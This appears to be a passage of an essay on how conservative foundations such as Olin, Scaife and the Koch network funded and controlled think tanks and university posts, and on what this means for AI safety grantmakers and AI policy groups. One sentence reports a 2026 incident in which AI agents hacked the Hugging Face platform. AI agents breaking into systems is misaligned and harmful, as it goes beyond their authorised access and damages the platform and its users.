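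Cato's president, Edward Crane, insisted that losing the Kochs "would not be a devastating blow". But the brothers also had power over Cato as shareholders, who helped to choose its board. In 2012 Charles and David Koch sued over who owned some of the shares. The settlement abolished the shareholding arrangement, and Crane retired. Cato survived with its new board, but the dispute shows why a grantee should consider a donor's legal rights as well as the size of the grant.

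A donor can also stop giving. The Capital Legal Foundation received at least $1.7 million from Scaife between 1977 and 1987 and then closed. The end of Scaife's money may not have caused the closure, because Capital Legal had also lost its most famous case, a general's libel suit against the broadcaster CBS.

Scaife gave the magazine The American Spectator $2.3 million to investigate President Clinton. In 1997 the magazine ran a hostile review of a book by Christopher Ruddy, a reporter Scaife employed, and Scaife stopped funding it. Even when a grant has no written conditions, the grantee may have to guess which unwritten ones matter to the donor.

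An organization can survive losing its main funder. The Ford Foundation had been the Brookings Institution's main supporter for decades when it cut much of its core funding for think tanks in the 1970s and 1980s. By 2004 Brookings had a budget of $39 million, but it was already old and famous when Ford made the cuts, and it could raise money elsewhere. Early warning is very valuable to a younger group, and Olin's grantees had it because everyone knew that the foundation meant to close.

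### Who chooses the professors

Donors put more restrictions on their university grants because they feared losing control of the money. In 1978 Charles Koch described businessmen who paid for a "free enterprise" chair at their old university and then watched "in dismay" as the professor taught something else. An endowment makes this worse, because the university keeps the money whatever happens. George Pearson, who advised Koch, and Piereson, who advised Olin, both concluded that endowed chairs were a poor use of money, but the two foundations responded differently.

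According to Piereson in Philanthropy Roundtable's magazine, Olin generally renewed its three-year academic grants if the work had gone to plan and ended them if it hadn't. Olin never tried to impose a faculty appointment, which Piereson thought would ruin the candidate's chances and turn the faculty against the donor's later programmes. Instead, it let a sympathetic professor already at the university write the proposal.

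The relationships often lasted far longer than the individual grants. Olin paid for fellowships and research at Harvard for about five years before it launched an institute for strategic studies there in 1988, which it supported with about $500,000 a year. It also funded military historians at Yale for some fifteen years, at about $200,000 a year. Olin could end its support every three years and mostly chose to continue, so it did not have to promise fifteen years of funding in advance.

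Olin also named its programmes after fields of study, such as "law and economics" or "military history". Piereson warned against titles that announced a conclusion, such as a chair in free enterprise or a centre for proving Marxism false, because they invited doubts about academic integrity. A programme could also be named after a historical figure, as with Princeton's James Madison Program.

Critics see a neutral name as a disguise. Piereson did have political hopes for these programmes, and wrote that the law centres had strengthened the appreciation of markets and limited government. He later helped direct money to new campus programmes in Western culture and American institutions. According to History News Network's *Conservatives recruiting historians on campus to establish academic beachheads for their ideas*, he denied that their courses were ideological but said they worked against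 the thrust of courses on gender, race and class.

A better test than a name alone is whether the university can appoint someone who disagrees with the donor. Law and economics passed this test, since moderate liberals eventually came to dominate the field.

Koch's advisers were thinking about appointments much earlier. *Donor Intent of the Koch network* describes a 1976 conference paper in which Pearson praised an arrangement at the University of California, Los Angeles, where an outside foundation gave economics professors research grants on top of their salaries. This helped the department attract people and, Pearson said, let the foundation influence whom the department hired.

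The influence became explicit at Florida State University in 2007, when Bruce Benson, who chaired the economics department, sent his colleagues a memo about an offer from the Koch foundation and several allied donors. He told them that the donors would pay only for professors who shared their view of markets. "As we all know, there are no free lunches," he wrote. According to *Donor Intent of the Koch network*, Benson had first sent a draft to Koch representatives so they could check its accuracy.

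The university signed an agreement with the Koch foundation in 2008. The foundation pledged $1.5 million, and an advisory board that included its representatives screened candidates for the posts the money would fund. The foundation could also stop paying if the new professors did not meet its objectives. Most people outside the university learned of these terms only in 2011, when the St. Petersburg Times reported them. The university's leaders replied that the economics faculty had made the appointments and had hired nobody it did not want. After a faculty inquiry, the university negotiated a new agreement in 2013 that reduced the donors' role.

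George Mason University had similar agreements, which it released in 2018 after a former student requested them under public records law. Several, dating from 2003 to 2011, funded professors at the Mercatus Center, the free-market research centre on its campus. They let donors name two members of a five-person selection committee and help review the professors' performance. The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, pointed out that the university had kept the final decision, but he admitted the agreements fell short of his standards for academic independence. The Koch foundation said its newer agreements left hiring to the universities, and it promised to publish future multi-year agreements.

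The defence is partly right. At both universities the donors had a minority voice or a veto over their own money, and they could not make a department hire a professor it did not want. But they could still restrict the department's choice, because a candidate they disliked could lose the job before the faculty had compared everyone on merit. The arrangement also harms the people who are hired, because colleagues may suspect they were chosen for their politics.

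Donors keep some influence even when they have no seat on the committee. In 2016 Charlie Ruger, a Koch foundation official, told a conference that the foundation might promise a university $3 million or $4 million for the first three to five years but reviewed every grant annually. If the university spent the money on something else, he said, "the next check isn't coming". *Donor Intent of the Koch network* includes the talk, which campaigners recorded. Olin could also refuse to renew, so a department that wanted more Olin money had a reason to please Olin. But Olin decided after a programme had run for three years, while the Koch agreements gave donors a say before the professor had started teaching.

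AI safety funders face the same choice whenever they pay for a university post. A funder worried about catastrophic risk would naturally want the new professor to share that worry, but it would be safer to pay for a post in AI security or AI law, let the university fill it, and publish the agreement at the start.

### Coefficient Giving's terms

Coefficient Giving's recent grants are much larger than any single grant from Olin or Scaife, but they are not especially long. Epoch AI's $68 million grant lasts three years, the same length as Olin's academic grants, and Redwood Research's lasts two. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The announcement doesn't give a period for that grant or state how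 freely any of the recipients may spend their money.

Decisions have become much faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

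A patient funder can still decide quickly, because the speed of a decision and the length of a commitment are separate choices. A funder can spend a year investigating a six-month project, or promise five years of support after a week. Someone deciding whether to leave a well-paid job at an AI company for a new organisation will care about both. A fast answer lets the organisation start sooner, and a long commitment makes it less likely that the new job will disappear a year later.

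Deciding quickly makes a long first commitment riskier, since the funder has had less time to discover problems. One answer is to decide quickly on a small sum and take longer over the renewal. The grant to Tsimerman was an initial one, which leaves room for a slower decision on renewal. Epoch AI's new $68 million grant followed smaller ones. It is more than double what Coefficient Giving had given Epoch AI over the previous four years, and it raises annual support from less than $8.5 million to nearly $23 million.

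Olin tried out its people at Harvard for five years before paying for an institute, whereas Coefficient Giving chose to start Resolution with a very large sum because it already had high confidence in the team. If transformative AI may arrive within a few years, a five-year trial would use up most of the time available. But a mistake would be expensive, and hard to reverse after dozens of people had changed jobs.

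Rapid growth also makes the end of a grant more dangerous for the grantee. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. If Coefficient Giving declined to renew in three years, Epoch AI would have to replace nearly $23 million a year, and only a few other AI safety funders could provide that much. Scaife's share of Heritage's income fell because its other income grew faster than his gifts. When a main funder triples its support, the grantee has to triple its other income to keep that funder's share from rising. The funder could help, at little cost, by promising to announce its renewal decision a year before the money runs out.

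### When one donor pays for most of a field

Depending on one funder is a problem for policy groups even if the money never stops, because a legislator who distrusts the donor may dismiss the group's advice, as critics of the Horizon fellowships did. Coefficient Giving therefore thinks the source of money matters more in policy work than in work such as delivering medicines, where the patient doesn't care who paid.

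Many of its best grantees want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their income. That limit affects how much they can accept, and the arithmetic is simple. If a group will take no more than a share *s* of its income from Good Ventures, then:

*most that Good Ventures can give = s ÷ (1 − s) × money from everyone else*

With a limit of one half, every dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to give one more dollar, which Coefficient Giving calls an implicit match. With a limit of one third, each outside dollar allows only 50 cents more. To encourage groups to look for new donors, Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal matches, promising a dollar for every dollar a grantee raises elsewhere.

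Scaife set such a condition in the early 1990s, when Elliott Abrams, a former State Department official, wanted to write a book about American Jews. Scaife offered $175,000 if a Jewish donor or organisation would also contribute, and one did. The book therefore had some support from within the community it was about. A conservative AI policy group gains in a similar way from having a donor whom other conservatives recognise.

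Matching doubles the loss when a donor leaves, just as it doubles the value of each new gift. Suppose a group receives $2 million from Good Ventures and $2 million from one other donor, and limits Good Ventures to half of its income. If the other donor leaves, the group must either give up its limit or turn down the Good Ventures money too and lose its whole budget. A group with several smaller outside donors is much safer than a group with one.

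A grantee with several donors may still depend on one adviser's judgment. Coefficient Giving advises over 20 individual donors on AI safety. They make their own choices, and their names can help a grantee with legislators who distrust Good Ventures. But if most of them rely on Coefficient Giving's advice, a grantee that falls out of favour with it could lose several of them at once.

Coefficient Giving says it wants other funders partly because they can correct its mistakes. It admits it was slow to see how much more valuable AI progress had made technical safety research. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes its decisions independently, was already funding some of that work.

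## Judging grants before results arrive

A funder can only correct the mistakes it notices, and a policy grant may take ten years or more to produce a clear result. The Ash, Chen and Naidu study of Henry Manne's courses for judges appeared half a century after the first course. Donors have to renew or end most grants long before such evidence is available.

### Why policy work is hard to grade

Steven Teles, the historian of the conservative legal movement, and Mark Schmitt, a former policy director at the Open Society Institute, explained in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) why advocacy grants are hard to judge before results arrive. A food bank can count meals every day, but a group trying to change a law may see no progress for years and then a great deal at once.

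Their main example is a pair of American campaigns. One was for health reform, whose supporters had failed badly in the early 1990s. Over the decades, advocates spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and publicity, and worked out the technical details in advance. They also brought small businesses, which could have blocked a bill, into talks about common ground. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010.

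Climate campaigners prepared in much the same way for more than a decade. They united behind cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. They won support from large businesses, and former vice president Al Gore made an Oscar-winning film. But their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference in outcome may have been mainly "dumb luck", though they allow that one side may have carried out its plan more skilfully. A donor comparing the two plans in 2008 would have had little reason to rate one much higher than the other.

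Credit for a success is also hard to divide. Health reform drew on research at Dartmouth College about controlling costs, and on political organising that had little to do with health care. Every group has a reason to claim the decisive role, so a donor who funded five of them could count one victory five times.

Opponents adapt as well. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everyone did it. AI safety funders ran into this in 2024. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Alexander Berger (2025), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes that a well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation emerged that year and that he had not predicted its strength. California's legislature passed a bill requiring risk assessments from AI developers, but the governor vetoed it. The bill's original version had mobilised some influential opponents, and Berger wonders whether safety advocates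 could have avoided some of the backlash. A funder who counted the legislature's vote as progress would have missed that backlash.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on the average return from policy philanthropy. In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* (2013), he reports that he found no study covering a large number of attempts, and that the biggest claimed successes were generally the hardest to check.

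### Spread betting

Teles and Schmitt conclude that a donor should spread its bets across issues, organisations and strategies. It should judge the return on the whole portfolio, since any one grant may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the grantee. Much of the effort will look wasted afterwards, so staff need to be able to report failures without fearing for their jobs.

They also recommend evaluating grants over the longest practical time horizon, including the years after a law passes. The 1986 US tax reform looked momentous but was gradually undone, while airline deregulation survived strong early opposition. A donor who stopped evaluating when each bill passed would have rated the two equally.

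Their most radical suggestion is to assess organisations rather than single campaigns. They look for "strategic capacity", meaning the ability to notice political changes, understand opponents and adapt. A plan with interim targets is a poor substitute because it covers only the most likely course of events. Reaching a target can even do harm, because a minor reform may convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem and leave the campaigners exhausted. One of their models is the Institute for Justice, which can apply a general principle to hundreds of situations.

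### An illustration with 20 grants

In a hypothetical example, a funder gives $1 million to each of 20 projects, in ten yearly payments of $100,000. Eighteen projects produce nothing, and two eventually produce $30 million of value each. The portfolio turns $20 million into $60 million, even though 90 percent of the grants fail.

After three years no project has anything to show, and the funder reviews them all. Stopping a project saves the remaining $700,000.

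| What the review does | Total spent | Value produced | Value per dollar | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops nothing | $20.0 million | $60 million | $3.00 | $40.0 million |
| Stops one winner | $19.3 million | $30 million | $1.55 | $10.7 million |
| Stops one winner and nine failures | $13.0 million | $30 million | $2.31 | $17.0 million |
| Stops nine failures | $13.7 million | $60 million | $4.38 | $46.3 million |

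Ending funding for one winning project saves 3.5 percent of the budget but loses half of the value. Teles and Schmitt write that missing an unusual project that would have worked is as big a loss as funding one that fails. Here the missed project is a much bigger loss, because a failure costs $1 million and a missed winner costs $29 million.

The last row shows that a review can still pay for itself if it finds the right projects to stop. If the funder could put the $700,000 into new projects at its usual return of $3 per dollar, the money would produce $2.1 million. Continuing an existing project is therefore the better use of the money only if the project's chance of becoming a winner is above 2.1 ÷ 30, or 7 percent. Every project has a 10 percent chance before the review, so the funder needs only modest evidence against a project to stop it. But three years without a policy win is not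 evidence against a project in this example, because the eventual winners have no policy wins by then either.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's work against smoking is a real example of a similar delay. According to Karnofsky, the foundation began this work in 1991 and was spending about $20 million a year on it by 1993, but smoking rates and policy showed little progress until after 1996. The foundation eventually spent about $700 million, and according to its evaluation, the work led to 5 to 14 million fewer smokers. If the number was 10 million, the foundation spent $70 per person. Karnofsky had not checked the figures, but if they are even roughly right, ending the programme in 1994 would have been a serious mistake.

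Luck still affects the results of a whole portfolio. If each of the 20 projects has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the funder has a 12 percent chance of getting no winners (0.9^20). The risk is higher if many of the projects depend on the same event, such as an election. A bad funder who expects nine in ten projects to fail can also use this argument to excuse almost any record.

### Personal judgement and favouritism

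Many conservative foundations judged grantees by staying close to them. Teles and Schmitt say that the foundations' staff spent much of their time reading what grantees wrote, instead of demanding metrics and long reports, and that their boards trusted them to recognise good work. This adds almost no work for the grantee, and a think tank can't easily fake a good book. Counting could also mislead these donors, as it did when Olin counted how many of its former fellows had become professors.

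Teles and Schmitt compare a good grantmaker to an intelligence analyst, who draws on official figures, trusted insiders and people known to lie. They want grantmakers to stay in their jobs for years, because advocates admit their problems only to people they trust.

Years of closeness to grantees also produce friendships, which can turn judgement into favouritism. A grantmaker may mistake agreement for quality, or find it painful to refuse a friend's renewal. Asking other people in the field only partly helps. Teles and Schmitt warn that competitors for the same money judge too harshly, friends judge too generously, and all advocates have reasons to exaggerate their own importance.

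People outside a funder's network may never be considered. The Federalist Society's founders reached Olin through a well-connected friend, and equally able students without such a friend may have had no way to reach it. One safeguard is to pay for outside criticism, as Scaife did with the Horowitz report.

### The case for measuring advocacy

Nathan Huttner, Jason Blau and Ivan Barkhorn, writing for the consultancy Redstone Strategy Group, replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that trained judgement is less reliable than Teles and Schmitt suppose. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop good intuition when their environment is regular and they practise for a long time, as chess players do. Policy campaigns are irregular and can take years. Someone who has just won with a publicity campaign may overrate publicity next time.

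This is a good objection, especially for predictions about whether a bill will pass. Grantmakers can more easily learn to judge whether an organisation hires well and writes accurately, because they see many examples every year.

Huttner and colleagues propose scoring each campaign from 1 to 5 on nine conditions, which they group into three stages:

| Stage | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Reaching the agenda | Working institutions, an open policy window, a feasible solution |
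| Adoption | A flexible plan, strong leaders, an influential coalition, a mobilised public, powerful champions inside government |
| Implementation | An institution willing and able to carry out the policy |

They average the scores within each stage to estimate its chance of success, and then multiply:

*chance of success = chance of reaching the agenda × chance of adoption × chance of implementation*

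*return per dollar = value of the policy × increase in the chance of success ÷ cost of the campaign*

Suppose the three chances are 80, 50 and 90 percent, which gives 36 percent overall. If a $2 million campaign raises the chance of adoption from 50 to 70 percent, the overall chance rises to 50.4 percent. For a policy worth $50 million, the extra 14.4 points are worth $7.2 million, or $3.60 per dollar spent.

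The Western Energy Project used this method in its campaign to limit oil shale leasing on public land. It estimated that its involvement raised the chance of success from about one in five to one in two. More usefully, staff learned from the scoring that they were courting officials who had no authority over the decision. The estimates also change a lot. Campaigners trying to protect Wyoming land from drilling lost their main champion when a senator died in 2007, but found another and won in 2009. A funder who acted on the low score after the senator's death might have withdrawn too early.

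Averaging also hides fatal weaknesses. A campaign with four perfect adoption scores and no champion in government still averages 4.2 out of 5. The scores often come from the same advocates and experts whose intuition the method is meant to correct. To test the method, funders would have to score many campaigns in advance and check whether those given a 70 percent chance of success succeed about 70 percent of the time.

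Teles and Schmitt named the Walton Family Foundation as a funder that assesses advocates the way they recommend. Three people from that foundation, Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, later argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that "hard" measurement works for advocacy. They ask each grantee to state who will achieve what, how much, by when, and how anyone will know. Grantees can formally amend the targets later.

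Their example is the New Teacher Project, a nonprofit that published a report on teacher quality in 2009. Education Secretary Arne Duncan soon cited it in a speech. For a later report, the foundation measured press coverage and then downloads. The speech is good evidence that the first report reached someone powerful. Downloads are much weaker evidence, because people can download a report without changing their minds or even reading it.

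In Firetail's 2023 interview *A shield not a sword*, Teles called figures such as downloads "vanity metrics". He said advocates could use the 2011 article to resist unreasonable demands from donors. He compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, where the advocate has to have a bullet ready but mostly chance decides when it fires. He therefore thinks people read too much into political victories.

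Teles accepts measurement that an organisation uses to improve its own work, but he worries that it becomes an audit once a donor starts looking at it. Schmitt advised evaluating things you don't already know and really want to know. By that test, the Western Energy Project's scoring was worthwhile, because its staff learned something and changed course.

### Hits-based giving at Coefficient Giving

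Open Philanthropy's *Hits-based Giving* (2016) describes an approach close to spread betting. Karnofsky wrote that a few enormous successes probably account for most of philanthropy's impact, and that the organisation would support work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the possible gain was large enough. One of his examples was the conservative legal movement, as Teles describes it.

Expected value, the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability, is central to this approach. A $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. But if the true chance is 2 percent, the second grant prevents only 100 deaths in expectation. The result of one grant can't show which figure was right. The results of a hundred similar grants probably could, since about ten should succeed if the chance is 10 percent and about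 two if it is 2 percent.

Coefficient Giving's staff record predictions about the grants they approve, and Open Philanthropy has published statistics on their accuracy. This practice goes further than anything Teles and Schmitt proposed and makes failures harder to explain away.

Coefficient Giving also uses a cost-effectiveness bar, the minimum good per dollar it must expect from a grant. Berger says a bar keeps a funder open to strategies it didn't think of, because any proposal that clears the bar should get money. A bar is less useful for finding new projects. Many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were far above the bar, but they became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or helped build the grantee organisation.

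Some projects that received early grants have clearly grown. Berger reports that the first grant to what became MATS, in 2019, was $250,000 for a student side project, whose first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse a July 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for software developers. But funders choose which successes to describe. The forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 towards a study that would count the successes.

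Coefficient Giving has also published some of its mistakes. In 2025 Berger attributed its slowness on technical safety mainly to difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointing earlier grants. Spending on this research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. This case resembles the three-year review in the example, since poor early results discouraged the funder shortly before the work became more valuable. Berger also admits that no one in the organisation was clearly responsible for work on securing AI systems against theft, although it had recognised the problem early.

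Both admissions are about doing too little, which a funder that wants to expand can admit more comfortably than having backed the wrong people.

### The OpenAI grant

The best-known test of this approach is the $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The money was general support, but its main purpose was to gain influence. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks.

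It also wrote down the questions it would ask later: whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and whether it and OpenAI still agreed about the risks. It planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one before any renewal. These are sensible questions for a patient funder because they can be answered before any policy or technology is finished.

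The prediction that OpenAI would become important was right. It is harder to judge whether the board seat did much good, because outsiders can't see most board discussions. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, when his wife was helping to launch the rival company Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it that year. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

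Critics objected early, mainly to the price of the board seat (Hoffman, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, 2017). Others later argued that OpenAI had sped up AI development and left less time to prepare. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, however, wrote in the online discussion *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023) that the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best. The two sides disagree mostly about what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky, and the public evidence can't settle that. Berger's admissions about slow spending don't cover this grant, so it would be wrong to list it as an error the funder has conceded.

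The grant also shows how close a funder and grantee can be. The OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that excluding friends would mean losing some of the best ideas, and that staff should instead declare their relationships internally, look for counter-arguments and consult colleagues without such ties. In August 2017 the organisation stopped publishing personal relationships with grantees, which made it harder for outsiders to check whether those safeguards work.

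### What a funder can check early

Before any law changes, a funder can look for signs that an organisation is becoming useful and influential. Any one sign can mislead, so it helps to check several.

| Early sign | How to check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers rely on the work | Ask officials whom they consult, without naming the grantee | They may consult people who agree with them |
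| The work is good | Read it, and pay a critic to read it | Readers may reward their own opinions |
| The group adapts | Compare its tactics before and after a defeat | Constant change may mean it has no direction |
| Other organisations hire its staff | Follow people after they leave | They might have done as well anyway |
| Its predictions come true | Record probabilities at the start and score them later | Staff may choose easy questions |
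| It can protect a gain | Ask what it would do if opponents tried to reverse one | A written plan costs little |

Teles and Schmitt point out that a group may be helping its whole field when it trains young advocates and loses them to more prominent employers, even though high staff turnover usually looks like a weakness.

A sign doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth checking. In the portfolio of 20 grants, suppose that after three years officials consult 80 percent of the eventual winners but only 30 percent of the failures. About 23 percent of the projects they consult will become winners, compared with about 3 percent of the rest. Three percent is below the 7 percent threshold, so the funder should move the money for the projects nobody consults to new ones if it expects those to earn the usual return. If it has no better use for the money, the threshold falls to 0.7 ÷ 30, or about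 2 percent, and it should keep paying for all 20.

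## Turning research into law and policy

Officials may consult a think tank for years without changing any rules. For its research to become policy, someone has to write it into a bill or regulation, and enough people with votes have to support it. The conservative foundations' grantees sent staff into government, kept proposals ready for a change in political or economic conditions, and organised pressure on politicians.

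### Heritage and the Reagan administration

Before the 1980 presidential election, the Heritage Foundation brought together more than 200 contributors to write a plan for a conservative administration. The plan, *Mandate for Leadership*, ran to about 1,100 pages and went through the government department by department. Heritage gave it to Ronald Reagan's transition team in November. Several contributors then took jobs in the administration, where they could carry out their own recommendations.

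Heritage later said that the administration had adopted or begun about 60 percent of its roughly 2,000 recommendations within a year. That figure may overstate Heritage's influence, because Heritage did the count itself and Reagan had campaigned on many of the same ideas. But a new administration has thousands of posts to fill and little time, so even officials who already agreed with Heritage could use a list of specific rules to change. Scaife's gifts, which were mostly unrestricted and made up about a sixth of Heritage's income at the time, suited a project whose value depended on who won the election.

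The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". On this view, a think tank should keep unpopular proposals up to date because it can't know when politicians will need them.

### Welfare reform, from a book to a law

American welfare reform took twelve years. In 1984 Charles Murray, then a little-known researcher, published *Losing Ground*, which argued that federal anti-poverty programmes had made poverty worse by making it easier not to work or marry. The Manhattan Institute supported him while he wrote the book and then promoted it, with money from Olin and Scaife. Murray proposed abolishing federal welfare for people of working age. Few politicians would go that far, but many came to accept his claim that welfare harmed the people who received it.

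The states then tried milder versions. In the late 1980s Wisconsin's governor, Tommy Thompson, began tying benefits to work and school attendance. The Hudson Institute, another think tank, later helped the state design a programme that replaced cash welfare with work. The Bradley Foundation, which Olin's former director Michael Joyce now ran, helped pay for the planning.

Bill Clinton promised in his 1992 presidential campaign to "end welfare as we know it", and two years later the Republicans won control of Congress. Robert Rector, an analyst at Heritage, helped them write the work requirements in their welfare bill. Clinton vetoed two versions and signed a third in August 1996. The law ended poor families' guarantee of cash assistance, gave the states fixed grants instead, and limited most federally funded benefits to five years.

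Different donors paid for the book, the state experiment and the think tank that advised Congress. Olin and Scaife helped put welfare on the agenda, but none of the donors controlled what Congress did about it. The law was much milder than Murray's plan, and the time limit also came in good part from David Ellwood, a liberal Harvard economist who wanted to combine it with far more help for the working poor.

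### The Koch network moves into politics

The Kochs went furthest in organising political pressure. In *The Koch Effect*, the Harvard political scientists Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez (2016) traced the network's growth by dating the organisations the brothers founded or controlled. The earliest developed ideas. These were the Cato Institute, founded in 1977, and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which came soon afterwards. The brothers also tried party politics, with little success, and David Koch ran for vice-president as a Libertarian in 1980. In 1984 came Citizens for a Sound Economy, which lobbied and campaigned for lower taxes and less regulation. This order roughly matches Fink's three stages.

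In 2003 the Kochs began holding twice-yearly seminars for wealthy donors. Thirteen people attended the first. Later seminars drew more than 400, who paid at least $100,000 to attend and watched Republican politicians compete for their approval. Donors pledged just under $300 million in 2014. The Democracy Alliance, the closest liberal equivalent, could claim credit for about $69 million in gifts in 2013. *When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces* (Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar, 2022) argues that research on individual billionaires misses this kind of sustained cooperation.

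Citizens for a Sound Economy split in 2004 after the Kochs fell out with its chairman, Dick Armey, and the Kochs built Americans for Prosperity in its place. The new group had paid directors in 19 states by the end of 2007, which means much of its growth came before Barack Obama's presidency. By 2015 it had directors in 34 states, which held four fifths of the American population, and was in contact with almost 2.5 million volunteers. It lobbies state legislatures, scores politicians' votes, buys advertisements, and sends volunteers to hearings and protests. It keeps working between elections, when most campaign groups shrink.

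The volunteers don't elect the leaders or choose the issues. National managers appoint the state directors, and in the first fifteen states, directors who had left had served an average of 21 months. The organisation also withdrew from some places, including Oregon, where it closed after six years.

By late 2015 the whole network employed 1,200 full-time staff in 107 offices, about three and a half times as many as the Republican Party's national committees. Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez also added up the budgets of the main organisations on the right in 2002 and 2014. The party committees' share of the total fell from 53 to 30 percent, while that of donor groups outside the party rose from 6 to 26 percent. Koch organisations accounted for 76 percent of the budgets of groups founded since 2002. These shares are rough, because a dollar may appear twice if a donor group passes it to another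 organisation on the list.

Their evidence about the network's effect on the party comes largely from careers and votes. They followed 58 state directors of Americans for Prosperity and found that about two thirds had worked for Republican campaigns or officeholders before joining, and close to a third moved into such jobs afterwards. Staff of older anti-tax groups such as the Club for Growth rarely did either. Farrell, who interviewed the two researchers in 2016, pointed out that Corey Lewandowski, a former New Hampshire director of Americans for Prosperity, was then running Donald Trump's presidential campaign.

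Republicans in Congress also voted with Americans for Prosperity more often, rising from 73 percent of the time in 2007 to 88 percent in 2015. This is weaker evidence, because the organisation chooses which votes to score and angry conservative voters were pushing the party in the same direction. The conflicts with business are more informative. Skocpol (2016), in *Billionaires against Big Business*, reports that scorecards from 2007 to 2014 show a widening split between the Koch network and the US Chamber of Commerce. Some state chambers wanted federal money to expand Medicaid, the health programme for the poor, and Americans for Prosperity fought the expansion. A party that simply followed business would have had less reason to refuse the money.

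The published version, *The Koch Network and Republican Party Extremism* (2016), concludes that the network was pulling the party sharply to the right on economics. But Trump won the nomination that summer while opposing free trade and promising to protect Social Security, both against the network's wishes. The network could not choose the party's nominee, though its organisation helped Republicans resist new regulation and spending.

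### What American tax law allows

The Kochs needed several kinds of organisation partly because American law treats research, lobbying and election spending differently.

| Type of organisation | Lobbying on bills | Spending for or against candidates | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | A heavy tax makes it impractical | Forbidden | Gifts are tax-deductible |
| Public charity, or 501(c)(3) | Limited | Forbidden | Gifts are tax-deductible |
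| Social welfare group, or 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Allowed if it is not the main activity | No deduction; names usually stay private |
| Super PAC, a type of election committee | Allowed, but not its purpose | Unlimited, if independent of the candidates | No deduction; names are public |

A public charity can choose a lobbying limit set by formula: 20 percent of its first $500,000 of spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, with a cap of $1 million on the total. A charity that spends $2 million may spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. It may use at most a quarter of that, $62,500, to ask the public to contact legislators.

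Research that covers a bill fairly usually doesn't count as lobbying, even if it reaches a firm conclusion, as long as it doesn't urge readers to contact their legislators. Technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing doesn't usually count either. So a think tank can use charitable money to do a great deal to shape a law. But a campaign to pass the law will soon need a 501(c)(4), so many groups run a charity and a 501(c)(4) side by side. Americans for Prosperity, for example, is a 501(c)(4) with a sister charity under the same board.

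These rules push AI safety money towards research. Good Ventures can pay for a study of AI regulation far more easily than for a campaign to pass an AI bill, and it can't pay to elect the bill's author. A rich individual can do all three, but gets no tax deduction for the last two. A super PAC must name its donors, but if one of them is a 501(c)(4), the public may not learn who originally gave the money.

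### AI policy groups and the laws they helped to write

AI policy in 2026 has research institutes, such as CSET and RAND, and smaller groups that draft and promote bills. The smaller groups' role is easiest to document in California, where the legislature records a bill's outside sponsors. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a Coefficient Giving grantee, sponsored SB 1047, the safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

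After the veto, the governor asked a group of academics and policy experts for recommendations. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53. Encode, which began as a youth group, and the Secure AI Project were among its sponsors. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

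New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill. In December 2025 the news site Transformer reported that the governor wanted to replace the bill's entire text with wording from SB 53. She signed the act that month after the legislature agreed to amendments based largely on the Californian law. When she wanted a compromise, she could draw on a text that had already got past another governor's objections.

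California's effort took less than two years from the first bill to a signed law, compared with twelve for welfare reform. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and its supporters gave up much of SB 1047 to get it passed.

Groups with bolder proposals have had less success. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to require licences for the most advanced AI systems. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. The center closed in 2025 when its money ran out.

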